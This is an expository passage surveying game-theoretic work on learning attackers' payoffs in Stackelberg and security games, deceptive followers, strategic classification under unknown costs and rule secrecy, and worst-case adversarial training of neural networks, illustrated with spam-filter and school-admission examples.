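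For *n* targets and a fixed level of precision, the number of queries grows roughly as *n*^6.5, so doubling the number of targets multiplies the bound by about 90. The result also requires every nonempty region to have a certain minimum size. If the attacker chose a harmless target only when the guards' probabilities had exactly the right values, the defender might never find those values.

*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reduced the bound to roughly *n*³, so doubling the number of targets multiplies it by 8. Its method tests each known target by giving it as much protection as its assumed region allows and removing all protection from targets that the attacker has never chosen. If the attacker still prefers the known target, this single query shows that it would not switch to an undiscovered target anywhere in that region.

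### A reply hidden in a corner

Games in general have no such shortcut. Peng and colleagues construct a game in which the follower may have a reply that is very good for the leader but is a best response only when the leader divides its probability almost evenly among one particular half of its moves. The leader knows everything about the follower's payoffs except which half that is and whether there is one.

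There are 184,756 ways to choose half of 20 moves, and about 138 billion ways to choose half of 40. Each query can test at most one half, because the regions for different halves don't overlap. Peng and colleagues prove that the number of queries every algorithm needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of leader moves.

Their own algorithm for general games queries the corners of each assumed region. If the attacker gives the same reply at every corner, it gives that reply at every point between them, because the regions are convex. The algorithm is efficient if either player has a small, fixed number of moves, as when a provider mixes three or four filters. For a provider that wants to randomise among thousands of settings, response queries may be a poor substitute for knowing the attacker's payoffs.

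### Honest answers

These algorithms all assume that the follower gives its true best response to every query. To exclude followers who mislead the leader, Letchford and colleagues assume that the leader meets a new follower in every round, or that the follower cares only about the current round. Blum and colleagues consider the approach reasonable for smugglers but questionable for terrorists.

How much reason a spammer has to respond falsely depends on its share of the spam. If thousands of small spammers send the mail, each has little reason to accept a bad week just to mislead the provider, because the others would get most of the benefit. An operation that sends a large share has a much stronger reason.

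Suppose *s* is 1, but the attacker behaves as if it were 0.4, so it won't leave email until *p* reaches 0.8. The defender tries *p* = 0.5 and then 0.75, and the disguised spam continues both times. Driving the attacker away would apparently require a *p* above 0.75 and leave the defender with less than −2.25, so the defender runs the Light filter instead, which gives it −2.

During the two weeks of testing, the attacker earns 1 and then 0.5, a total of 0.5 less than it would earn by sending text messages. It then earns 2 a week instead of 1, so it makes up the loss in the first week after testing. Pretending that *s* is any other value below 2/3 has the same effect, because driving the attacker away would again leave the defender worse off than the spam does.

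The defender cannot detect the lie from the attacker's later behaviour, because an attacker with *s* = 0.4 would also disguise its spam under the Light filter. The defender ends up playing Light, its maximin strategy, which it could have chosen without running any tests.

An attacker who cared only about the current week wouldn't accept the temporary loss. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies followers who look ahead and may choose a worse action now to get a better outcome later. It uses learning methods that can cope with some misleading responses.

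### The best lie in a security game

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) described a general model in which a follower imitates another follower with different payoffs. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) then showed that in security games, the defender's efforts to learn the attacker's payoffs usually end as they did in the spam example.

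In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed attack. If the defender knows these payoffs, it guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker's expected gain is then 0.75 from either target. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor and attacks A, so the defender's expected payoff is −0.25.

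Now suppose the attacker responds to every query as if A, like B, were worth only 1. The defender concludes that it should guard each target half the time. The attacker then attacks A and earns 1.5, twice as much as before, while the defender gets −0.5. Attacking A is also a best response for an attacker with these false payoffs, so the real attacker can keep up the pretence indefinitely.

Guarding each target half the time is the defender's maximin strategy. Suppose the attacker can imitate any payoffs that make a successful attack better than a failed one. Gan and colleagues prove that, in every security game of this kind, at least one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy guards every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, all the best lies lead the defender to a maximin strategy. The attacker can then behave as if the game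 were zero-sum.

This is because no lie can push the defender's payoff any lower. In the example, the defender can guarantee itself −0.5 whatever the attacker's payoffs are. To earn more than 1.5 from A, the attacker would need the defender to guard A less than half the time. An attack on A would then give the defender less than −0.5, so the defender would never commit to this, because the maximin strategy is better against any attacker it might believe it is facing. The same argument works for every target. The attacker can therefore do no better than choose its favourite target against the maximin strategy, which it can do by pretending that the game is zero-sum.

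This argument assumes that the attacker keeps responding falsely after the defender has committed, but the attacker might do better for a while by going back to its true preferences. In the spam example, an attacker with *s* = 1 could pretend that *s* was 1.2, wait for the defender to settle on *p* = 0.4, and then go back to disguising its spam. It would earn 1.2 and leave the defender with −2.4, which is worse than the maximin payoff. Gan and colleagues set this possibility aside because the defender would notice the change.

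### Committing to a policy

An attacker can easily manipulate a defender who always adopts the best commitment against the attacker it thinks it has found. Gan and colleagues therefore suggest committing to a policy, which specifies in advance what the defender will do for each set of payoffs it might learn. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which payoffs to imitate.

In the example with two targets, the defender could announce that whenever it learns that it should guard each target half the time, it will guard B only 49% of the time. An attacker that valued both targets at 1 would then attack B. The lying attacker must also attack B to keep up its pretense, so it earns only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would have earned by responding honestly.

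A policy can also help in the spam example. A defender who infers that *s* is 0.4 could still set *p* = 0.8 instead of using Light. An attacker whose *s* is really 1 would then leave email and earn 1, so it would gain nothing by lying. But if *s* really is 0.4, the defender gets −2.4 instead of the −2 it would get with Light. The attacker could also pretend that *s* was even lower, so the policy must cover that case too.

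To compare policies, Gan and colleagues shift all payoffs so that none is negative. For each type of attacker, they divide the defender's payoff under the policy by the payoff it would have had if that attacker had been honest. A policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. In the two-target example, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs gives 0.75 against an honest attacker and 0.5 against the liar. The ratio for this attacker is therefore 2/3 if the defender ignores the possibility of lies. Comparing worst-case payoffs wouldn't help, because no policy can beat the maximin payoff against an attacker for whom the game really is zero-sum.

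When the number of possible types is finite, they can find the most efficient policy for security games in polynomial time, though the corresponding problem for Stackelberg games in general is NP-complete. Their algorithm picks a ratio to achieve and goes through the types in order, starting with those against whom the defender would do best if they were honest. For each type, it looks for a level of protection that achieves the ratio without tempting any earlier type to imitate this one. It then raises or lowers the ratio depending on whether it succeeded. Under the resulting policy, every type does best by being honest. No target gets more protection than it would in the ordinary equilibrium against an honest attacker of that type, so the defender in effect rewards attackers for honesty.

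A simpler policy can handle an unlimited number of types. In equilibrium, several targets are often equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender can steer it towards one of them by slightly reducing the protection there. Under the simpler policy, the defender picks among these targets at random, favouring those that are better for itself. An honest attacker gets the same payoff from any of them, but a liar may have to attack a target it doesn't want. In the example, this reduces the liar's average payoff from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than it would get by being honest.

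Gan and colleagues tested the policies in randomly generated games, typically with 100 attacker types, 50 targets and 10 guards, and averaged each result over at least 50 runs. When they generated all the types at random, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. When they added a type for whom the game was zero-sum, the defender lost a lot by ignoring it, and the optimal policy sometimes recovered nearly all of that loss. With 5,000 types and 500 targets, computing the optimal policy took about eight minutes and computing the simpler one took 0.2 seconds, not counting the time to find the equilibria.

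The experiments confirm that one lie, which attackers have a strong incentive to tell, causes most of the damage. But the real attacker in these tests is always one of the types the defender considered, and both players know that set of types. The defender no longer has to trust the attacker's answers, but it still has to know in advance which attackers are possible.

### What a liar has to know

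Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extended the result beyond a finite list of possible payoffs. They showed that a follower can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal, whether the leader learns by observing best responses or by asking about payoffs directly. The leader therefore can't rely much on good lies being hard to compute.

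But to choose the best lie, the follower has to know the leader's payoffs so that it can predict how the leader will respond. A security-game attacker who wants to make the game look zero-sum has to know what the defender loses at each target. In the spam example, pretending that *s* is 0.4 works because the defender loses 3 when it uses the Strict filter. If it lost 2.1 instead, it would set *p* = 0.8, get a payoff of −1.68, and drive the attacker away despite the lie.

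An attacker who didn't know this cost could keep disguising its spam whatever the defender did. This would work for any cost above 2, though it might take longer and earn the attacker almost nothing while the filter was very strict. The attacker could also make response queries by imitating different payoffs and observing how the defender commits. Both sides would then be experimenting on each other, and neither could assume that the other's behaviour reflected its true payoffs.

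### Not asking at all

A defender that doesn't learn from the attacker's responses can't be misled by false ones. As before, if it knows only that *s* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, it can secure −1.8 with *p* = 0.6. Gan and colleagues note that methods based on such bounds, or on a known probability distribution over types, are immune to manipulation but produce weaker strategies.

The bounds also make lying less attractive if the defender experiments. An attacker who leaves email earns *s* whatever *p* is, so it gains nothing by persuading the defender to choose 0.6 instead of 0.5. The profitable lie was to pretend that *s* was below 2/3, and a defender who knows that *s* is at least 0.8 wouldn't believe it. The attacker could still overstate *s* and later stop pretending, but stopping would reveal the lie.

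This protection depends on where the bounds come from. The provider might estimate *s* from the price of bulk text messages and the usual profits from such advertising, which a single spammer can't easily influence. If it derived the bounds from the spammer's past behaviour, the spammer could have manipulated them in the same way as its responses to queries. An attacker could also have manipulated a prior that the defender estimates from earlier attacks. A defender who can't rule out values below 2/3 has to return to its maximin strategy.

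### Can repeated play close the gap?

In most of these models, one player plans ahead while the other responds honestly or follows a fixed learning procedure. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when both plan ahead.

In their model, a game is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, and the players then play it many times. Each player receives a signal, which is the actual game with some probability and otherwise another random draw from the same distribution. At the start, each player chooses an algorithm that determines its move in every round from its signal and what it has observed so far. Two algorithms are in equilibrium if neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching to another. Each player's benchmark is the average payoff it would get as a Stackelberg leader who knew the game.

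If one player knows the game for certain, there is always an equilibrium in which that player reaches its benchmark. In this equilibrium, the informed player plays its best commitment in every round, and the other player, the learner, uses a rule with no swap regret. This means that, in the long run, the learner couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one move with another. The rule needs only the learner's own payoffs, so it is uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense.

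A less careful learner can do worse. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) examines followers who favour moves that might still turn out to be good, given the payoffs they have seen. The leader rewards one of the follower's moves to make it look attractive, then changes its behaviour so that the move is no longer the follower's best. In a certain class of games, this earns the leader more than its Stackelberg payoff. A provider might try something similar by running the Strict filter until the spammer gives up on email, then the Light filter until the spammer tries again.

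The player who doesn't know the game isn't guaranteed to reach its benchmark. A simplified version of an example from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues shows why. The informed player chooses A or B, the uninformed player chooses D or E, and the two possible games are equally likely. Each cell gives the informed player's payoff first.

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, A** | 16, 1 | 16, −32 |
| **Game 1, B** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
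| **Game 2, A** | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| **Game 2, B** | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

The uninformed player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't tell from them which game it is playing. If it knew, it would commit to D in game 1, where the informed player always chooses A, and get 1. In game 2 it would commit to E, the informed player would respond with B, and the uninformed player would get 2. Its benchmark is the average of these two payoffs, 1.5.

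But the informed player gets only 0.1 in game 2 if this happens. If it instead always plays A, as it would in game 1, the uninformed player has to choose D to avoid losing 32. Both players then get 1. The informed player profits by imitating someone with different payoffs, like the spammer who pretends that text messages are worth little to it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives the uninformed player its benchmark in such a game. In game 1, the informed player can get 16 by always choosing A, and the uninformed player would then lose heavily by choosing E, so E must be rare. To average 1.5 overall, the uninformed player would need B and E to be the usual outcome in game 2. The informed player could then do better in game 2 by playing as it would in game 1, so the two algorithms wouldn't be in equilibrium.

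A better signal doesn't remove the problem. For any signal that falls short of certainty, there is a game in which the player who receives it misses its benchmark in every equilibrium, although the payoffs have to be more extreme. For a signal that reveals the game 90% of the time, the construction replaces the 16s in the table with 304 and the −32s with −608. The theorem shows only that such games exist.

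In a variant of the example with additional moves, there is an equilibrium in which the uninformed player learns which game it is playing from how play develops, but it cannot use this knowledge to reach its benchmark in any equilibrium. The informed player would avoid revealing the information if the uninformed player would use it against them. The benchmark is achievable again when the information comes from outside the game and becomes accurate enough over time. A spammer's leaked accounts could therefore be more useful to a provider than years of observing the spammer's behaviour.

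Ananthakrishnan and colleagues explain that earlier work reached more optimistic conclusions because it paired algorithms that weren't best responses to each other. A follower that answers response queries honestly is one example, since it could often do better by lying.

If neither player is certain of the game at the start, the one with the better signal may not do better, because one player's own payoffs may reveal the game to it after a single round while the other's reveal nothing. In the table above, a row player who didn't know the game could find out by playing A once, because it would get 16 in game 1 and at most 1 in game 2. The column player would learn nothing from its own payoff. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, for any two signals that fall short of certainty, either player can be the one that misses its benchmark, depending on the games. In the spam example, a spammer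 who isn't sure what text messages would earn can find out with one campaign, but the provider's own payoffs never depend on *s*, so it can learn about *s* only from what the spammer does.

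## From 2016: people who adapt to a classifier at a cost its designer does not know

People who are not attackers also change their data to suit a classifier. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, imagine a school that admits children based on the number of books in their homes, because it has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. Parents who find this out can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. They want to get their child admitted rather than to make the classifier fail, and if the child is a good student, the school wants to admit the child too.

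This shared interest rules out a zero-sum model. (Hardt and colleagues classify Dalvi and colleagues' model as zero-sum, although it gives the two players separate payoffs.) Hardt and colleagues' paper appeared at a conference in 2016 and gave its name to a line of research in which the defender, here called the designer, is usually a school, bank or employer.

### A rule that allows for gaming

The designer publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 to the people it accepts and −1 to the people it rejects. A person with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses *y* to maximise

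*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

A person gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected, so they change their features only if some acceptable *y* costs less than 2 to reach. The designer wants the rule to give the changed features the correct label for the original ones. As in Brückner and Scheffer's defender-first game, the designer must know the cost function, while the people need to know only the rule and their own costs.

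Suppose the right students to admit are those from homes with at least 50 books, and every family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. If the school requires 50 books, every family with 10 or more will get in. If it requires 90, only families that started with at least 50 will get in. Gaming then doesn't make admissions less accurate, although families with 50 to 89 books have to buy more.

Hardt and colleagues generalise this to separable costs. In the simplest case, each set of features *x* is assigned a number *g*(*x*), and changing *x* to *y* costs *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*), or nothing if that is negative. Everyone who changes then aims for the acceptable features with the lowest *g*, so whether a person is accepted depends only on *g*(*x*), and the designer only has to choose a cut-off. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can use labelled examples to learn a rule whose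 accuracy is as close as desired to the best that any rule could achieve once people respond to it. The best achievable accuracy may still be low if *g* has little to do with who deserves to be accepted. For cost functions in general, even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard.

### When the designer misjudges the costs

The school's limit of 90 is right only if families will buy up to 40 books. If they will buy only 30, the school rejects qualified families with 50 to 59 books. If they will buy 50, it admits unqualified families with 40 to 49.

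How much this matters depends on how many families are close to the line. Suppose all the qualified families have 52 books and all the others have 48. A school that expects families to buy 40 more has to require more than 88 books and no more than 92 to admit only the qualified ones. If families actually buy 45, the unqualified ones reach 93 and everyone gets in. If they buy only 35, the qualified ones reach 87 and nobody gets in. If the two groups were closer together, a smaller mistake would have the same effect.

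Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. For any two cost functions from a broad family, however similar, and any share *ε* up to one half, there is a population for which each cost function has a perfect classifier. But every classifier that is perfect under the first cost function misclassifies a share *ε* of people under the second, and every classifier that is perfect under the second misclassifies 1 − *ε* under the first. When *ε* is one half, a designer who is very slightly wrong about the costs can end up with a classifier no more accurate than a coin toss.

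Those populations are constructed to make the mistake as damaging as possible. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also consider a milder case, with two equally large groups that are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. Let *m* be the distance from the centre of each group to the ideal boundary, and *e* the designer's error about how far people will move towards acceptance. The designer's accuracy falls by

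Φ(*m*/*σ*) − ½[Φ((*m* − *e*)/*σ*) + Φ((*m* + *e*)/*σ*)],

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If *m* is 2*σ*, accuracy is 97.7% with no error. It falls to 92.0% if *e* equals *σ* and to 75.0% if *e* is 2*σ*, but an error of 0.2*σ* costs only about 0.2 percentage points.

A small error about movement therefore does fairly little harm here. But a small error about costs can mean a large error about movement when a feature costs little to change. Someone willing to spend 1 can move a feature by 50 units if each unit costs 0.02, and by 100 if each costs 0.01. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's illustrations, the loss of accuracy grows quickly towards one half as the number of features increases, even when the error about each feature's cost is small.

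Hardt and colleagues got a more reassuring result on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function roughly reflected the revenue a spammer loses by, for example, removing a link to malware. Their method beat a support vector machine even when the cost function was quite inaccurate and there was little gaming. But they chose which inaccuracies to test, so the result doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem.

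### Preparing for a range of costs

A designer might play safe by assuming that people can change their features more easily than they probably can. This worked fairly well in the spam example, where a filter slightly stricter than necessary lowered the defender's payoff only a little. It works less well when qualified people also have to change their features. Suppose the school thinks that families will buy between 30 and 50 books, and prepares for 50 by requiring 100. If they buy only 30, it rejects every qualified family that started with fewer than 70.

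Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead choose the classifier with the best worst-case result over a set of plausible costs. If families are evenly spread between 0 and 100 books, the school should require 90. Its error rate is then at most 10%, compared with 20% if it prepares for either end of the range. A wider range of 20 to 50 on either side of the true figure would weaken the guarantee, and there is no guarantee if the true cost lies outside the range.

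For linear classifiers with weights *β*, the method minimises the worst-case average of

max{0, 1 − *y*(*β*·*x* + *u*‖*β*‖\*)},

where *y* is 1 for qualified people and −1 for others. The term *u*‖*β*‖\* is the most that anyone can raise their score by changing features they can afford to change. It is the only part that depends on the costs, so the search for the worst cost function comes down to a search over one number. A penalty proportional to the same term makes the remaining problem convex, and the gap to the best worst-case loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* steps, apart from the error due to limited data.

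### Learning from one person after another

This caution applies to designers who get only one attempt. A designer who can keep changing the classifier can learn from how people respond, even with no initial idea of their costs. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* by Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), people arrive one at a time, each with their own costs and original features. The designer sees only the features each person submits and, afterwards, whether that person should have been accepted.

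In this model, only the people who should be rejected game the classifier. Dong and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which shouldn't force honest senders to manipulate their emails to get them delivered. The model therefore fits hostile attackers more closely than the school example does.

Suppose changing a message costs half the squared distance it moves. A spammer facing weights *β* then raises the message's score from *β*·*x* to *β*·*x* + ‖*β*‖². With logistic loss, the designer's loss on that message is

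log(1 + e^(*β*·*x* + ‖*β*‖²)),

which is a convex function of *β*, so the designer can approach the best weights by small improvements. (If honest senders gamed the filter too, their losses would not generally be convex.) The designer can't calculate which direction is an improvement, because it doesn't know how the spammer would have responded to other weights. Instead, it changes the weights slightly at random and uses the resulting loss to estimate the slope. With honest senders, it can calculate the slope directly.

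Dong and colleagues measure the designer's performance by Stackelberg regret, which is the designer's total loss minus the total loss the best fixed classifier would have had if senders had responded to it instead. If a constant share of senders are spammers, the regret after *n* messages with *d* features grows no faster than √*d* × *n*^(3/4). Halving the bound on average regret per message therefore takes 16 times as many messages, compared with four times as many if there are no spammers.

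Each classifier the designer deploys is in effect a response query, and the designer never works out the costs. The guarantee assumes honest responses, so it doesn't cover a spammer who responds falsely to influence later filters.

### What the designer sees

*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) shows that a designer who doesn't know people's costs can learn much faster if it sees their original features. In the paper's main model, each person can change their features by up to a personal distance that the designer doesn't know. The designer has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which would classify everyone correctly.

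If the designer sees a person's original features before choosing a rule, it can calculate how far the person would have to move to satisfy each candidate rule, and choose the one with the median distance. If an unqualified person passes, they would also have passed every closer rule, so the designer can discard those along with the rule it used. If a qualified person fails, it can discard the rule it used and every rule that was further away. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining rules, so with 1,000 candidates the designer makes at most about ten mistakes.

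A designer that sees the features only after choosing a classifier may make 999 mistakes. Imagine a college that knows exactly one of 1,000 certificates is a reliable sign of ability. If it accepts certificate 17 and an unqualified applicant already has that certificate, the college makes a mistake and learns only that certificate 17 is not the reliable one. The next unqualified applicant may have whichever certificate the college tries next. If the college had known which certificates the applicant held, it could have asked for a different one. Choosing at random spreads the mistakes over many more applicants (roughly a million, ignoring logarithmic factors), but doesn't lower the worst-case total.

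Knowing people's original features can therefore partly replace knowing their costs. But an email provider rarely has the original version of a disguised message. The advantage also depends on distance limiting which changes people can make. If each person's set of possible changes can be arbitrary, then in some cases the number of examples the designer needs grows about as fast as the number of rules on its list, even if it sees the original features first.

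### Keeping the rule secret

A school could also refuse to say how many books it requires. Parents would then have to work it out from which of their friends' children got in. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

where *f* is the designer's rule, *f̂* is people's estimate of it, and err(*f*, *f̂*) is the share of people whom the designer misclassifies when they respond to the estimate. If the price is positive, the designer would do better to publish the rule.

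Suppose again that families are evenly spread between 0 and 100 books, they will buy up to 40, and the school requires 90. If parents think the limit is 88, families with 50 to 87 books buy just enough to reach 88, families with 88 or 89 do nothing, and the school rejects them all. Its error rate rises from zero to about 40%. If parents think the limit is 92, the school rejects only the qualified families with 50 or 51 books, who don't think it is worth trying. People who game a rule tend to stop just past where they think the limit is, so even a slight underestimate can leave many of them short of the real one.

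Everyone whose result changes because of secrecy is rejected but would have been accepted if they had known the rule. Each of these rejections adds an error if the person is qualified and removes one if they aren't. Secrecy can't remove more errors than the designer would have made with a published rule, so the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people affected is more than twice the error rate under a published rule.

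Ghalme and colleagues tested this with simulated responses, using Hardt and colleagues' algorithm for the designer. With a single normally distributed feature, the price of opacity was about 0.5 when people had seen very few of the designer's decisions. It levelled off at about 0.3 after roughly 100 examples, even though people's estimates of the rule were nearly correct by then.

They also used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, and let applicants change six features, such as their available credit. Keeping the rule secret added about 9 percentage points of error when applicants had seen few examples, and about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule rejected about half the qualified applicants whom a published rule would have accepted. Applicants with few contacts on the site were especially disadvantaged because they had fewer examples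 to learn from. The experiment judged decisions against the site's own risk scores, not against whether applicants actually repaid their loans.

In both tests, the designer keeps a rule that it made for people who know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a designer who could predict people's responses to a secret rule could account for those responses when training. But a designer who hides its rule can no longer predict people's responses, even if it knows their costs exactly.

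### Telling people part of the rule

The argument for openness reverses when only attackers change their data. Secrecy then changes the decision only for people who should be rejected, and each change corrects a mistake, so for any given classifier the price of opacity can't be positive. An email provider therefore has no reason of this kind to publish its filter, though an attacker like the one Lowd and Meek describe can still learn about it by sending test messages.

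A designer who faces both kinds of people may do best to reveal only part of the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* by Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), people share a prior over the rules the designer might be using. The designer can narrow the possibilities by announcing a set of rules that includes the real one. People then weigh the probability of being accepted against the cost of changing.

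For example, suppose an employer will ask job candidates about one of ten topics, and only those who have prepared that topic pass. Passing is worth 1. Preparing a topic costs a qualified candidate 0.2 and an unqualified one 0.6. If the employer reveals nothing, each topic has a one in ten chance of coming up, so nobody prepares and everyone fails. If it names the topic, everyone prepares it and passes. If it names two topics, one of which is the real one, qualified candidates find it worthwhile to prepare both and unqualified candidates prepare neither, so all the qualified candidates pass and the others fail.

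To choose the right number of topics, the employer has to know both groups' costs and what candidates believe. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, even when a single number measures how qualified people are. They give efficient solutions for uniform priors. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies disclosure by designers who classify people one after another.

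### Who adapts faster

All these models assume that people respond before the designer changes the rule again. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, point out that whether they do depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a provider keeps the same filter for months, spammers have time to find the best disguise against it, so the provider is the leader. If it retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the filter soon adapts to each new disguise. The spammers are then the leaders, as in Liu and Chawla's models, and must anticipate the provider's response.

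The slower side therefore has to learn how the other responds. Neither knows the other's loss function at the start. A slow designer can use Dong and colleagues' method of changing the classifier slightly, waiting for people to adapt, and observing its own loss. A fast designer only has to keep minimising its own loss on the latest data. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each process approaches the results of the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. The difference in speed must be large enough, and people must learn well enough that no fixed choice would have served them noticeably better in the long run.

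Both sides can prefer that the people lead. Suppose a designer predicts a quality from one feature with variance 1, the true quality equals the original feature plus some noise, and people can add up to 2 to the feature. Leaving out the noise, the results are:

| | Weight on the feature | Amount people add | Rise in prediction | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer leads** | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
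| **People lead** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When people lead, they hold back because adding more would make the designer trust the feature less. But the model treats them as a single player. In a large population, each person would gain by adding the full 2 while everyone else held back, so holding back requires some coordination. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who went offline together to push up fares, which shows that such coordination is possible.

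They prove a similar result for logistic regression when only people who should be rejected can change their features. Neither side does worse when those people lead, and in some simulations both do better. In zero-sum games where both players choose single moves, a player never does worse by following than by leading.

The spam example shows that this doesn't hold for every attacker. If the Strict filter costs the provider 1, the spammer leaves email and a fast provider gets 0, while a slow one that commits to the best mix gets −0.5. If it costs 3, the fast provider gets −2 and the slow one gets −1.5. A provider with a high cost of strictness does better by adapting slowly, but then it has to know or learn *s*, the spammer's payoff from switching.

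The provider may not have this choice. Zrnic and colleagues let the designer choose its speed while the other side's speed stays fixed, but a spammer who generates messages automatically may be able to change them faster than the provider can retrain its filter.

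## From 2018: worst-case training of neural networks and language models

A defender who can't find out what the attacker wants can use a maximin strategy instead. This became the standard defence for neural networks, which can make large errors after tiny changes to their input. In Rios Insua and colleagues' example, a simple network recognises 99% of handwritten digits, but only 62% after an attack alters the images slightly. One altered 2 still looks like a 2 to a person, but the network classifies it as a 7.

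Adversarial training, in the form that a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues made popular, prepares the network for the worst allowed change to each input. The defender solves

min over *θ* of E[max over ‖*η*‖ ≤ *ε* of error(*f*_θ(*X* + *η*), *Y*)].

Here *X* is an image, *Y* its true class, *η* a change to the image, and *f*_θ the network with parameters *θ*. The error is 1 if the network assigns the altered image to the wrong class and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all images. In practice, the training program alters an image in several small steps that make the network do worse on it, pulling the change back whenever it exceeds *ε*. It then adjusts the network to do better on the altered image, and repeats.

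This is a zero-sum game, so the defender needs no further information about the attacker's payoffs, as in Liu and Chawla's constant-sum spam model. But it needs to know which changes the attacker can make. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually let each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A conspicuous patch stuck onto the image would break this limit, so the training gives no assurance against it. Rios Insua and colleagues report that some researchers want to replace such limits with more realistic models of attacks.

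### When the order of moves matters

In the formula, the attacker chooses *η* after seeing the network. If the order of moves makes no difference, the game has a saddle point, which in a zero-sum game is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Sion's minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point if the loss is continuous, convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's, and both players choose from bounded convex sets that include their boundaries. A neural network's loss is generally neither convex in the defender's choice nor concave in the attacker's.

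For example, suppose the defender can choose between two networks and the attacker between two changes to an image. Change A fools only network 1, and change B fools only network 2. If the defender moves first, the attacker picks the matching change and the error is 1. If the attacker moves first, the defender picks the other network and the error is 0. If each player instead chooses between their two options with equal probability, the average error is 1/2 and neither can do better. This holds only if the attacker can't see which network the defender has drawn, as in the spam game with commitment.

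*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that the game it studies has no equilibrium in which both players choose single moves, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one has a lower worst-case risk. The attacker in that game doesn't randomise, but Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues let both players do so in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), and show that the order of moves then doesn't affect the game's value. Approximate equilibria, in which neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy, therefore always exist. They are harder to find because many methods for similar games don't work with a limit on how much the attacker can change an input, according to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023).

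### White-box attackers and payoffs

Papers on neural networks usually describe attackers as white-box or black-box. Rios Insua and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows every aspect of the system, and a black-box attacker as one who can only send it queries. A grey-box attacker falls in between. These labels mainly describe what the attacker knows about the defender's move and data, and they don't specify what the defender knows about the attacker.

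The attacker in the min-max formula is white-box, since it sees the network before choosing a change. Like a spammer who knows the filter, it may still not know the defender's payoffs. It would need those payoffs only to do the most damage, for example by making a driverless car misread the signs that matter most to its maker.

Rios Insua and colleagues classify the attacker's goals separately from its knowledge. An attacker may want to get certain inputs misclassified, to cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable, or to obtain private information about the system. Both white-box and black-box attackers can have any of these goals.

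### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Brückner and Scheffer objected that worst-case planning is too cautious against an attacker who pursues its own profit. Their objection also applies to neural networks. Suppose a bank has two networks for reading cheques. The ordinary one misreads 5% of unaltered cheques and 60% of cheques with the worst allowed changes. The adversarially trained one misreads 15% and 50%, respectively.

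The min-max formula selects the adversarially trained network. But fraudsters gain only by raising the amount on a cheque that they can cash, so they leave most cheques alone. If they make the worst allowed changes to a share *q* of cheques, the ordinary network misreads 5 + 55*q* percent of all cheques and the adversarially trained network misreads 15 + 35*q* percent. If all misreadings are equally costly, the ordinary network is better whenever *q* is below one half.

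The worst-case guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, because the maximum in the formula covers every allowed change, including the one a fraudster would choose. No attacker who stays within the limit can therefore make the adversarially trained network misread more than 50% of cheques. The bank might reasonably choose the network for this assurance if it had no idea how common fraud was. But the guarantee doesn't make the network the best choice against the fraudsters the bank faces, and it fails if they can make changes outside the allowed set.

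### The attacker's real objective

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The error in the formula jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. Training programs therefore use a smooth surrogate loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the network gives to the right class. The defender minimises this loss and the attacker maximises it.

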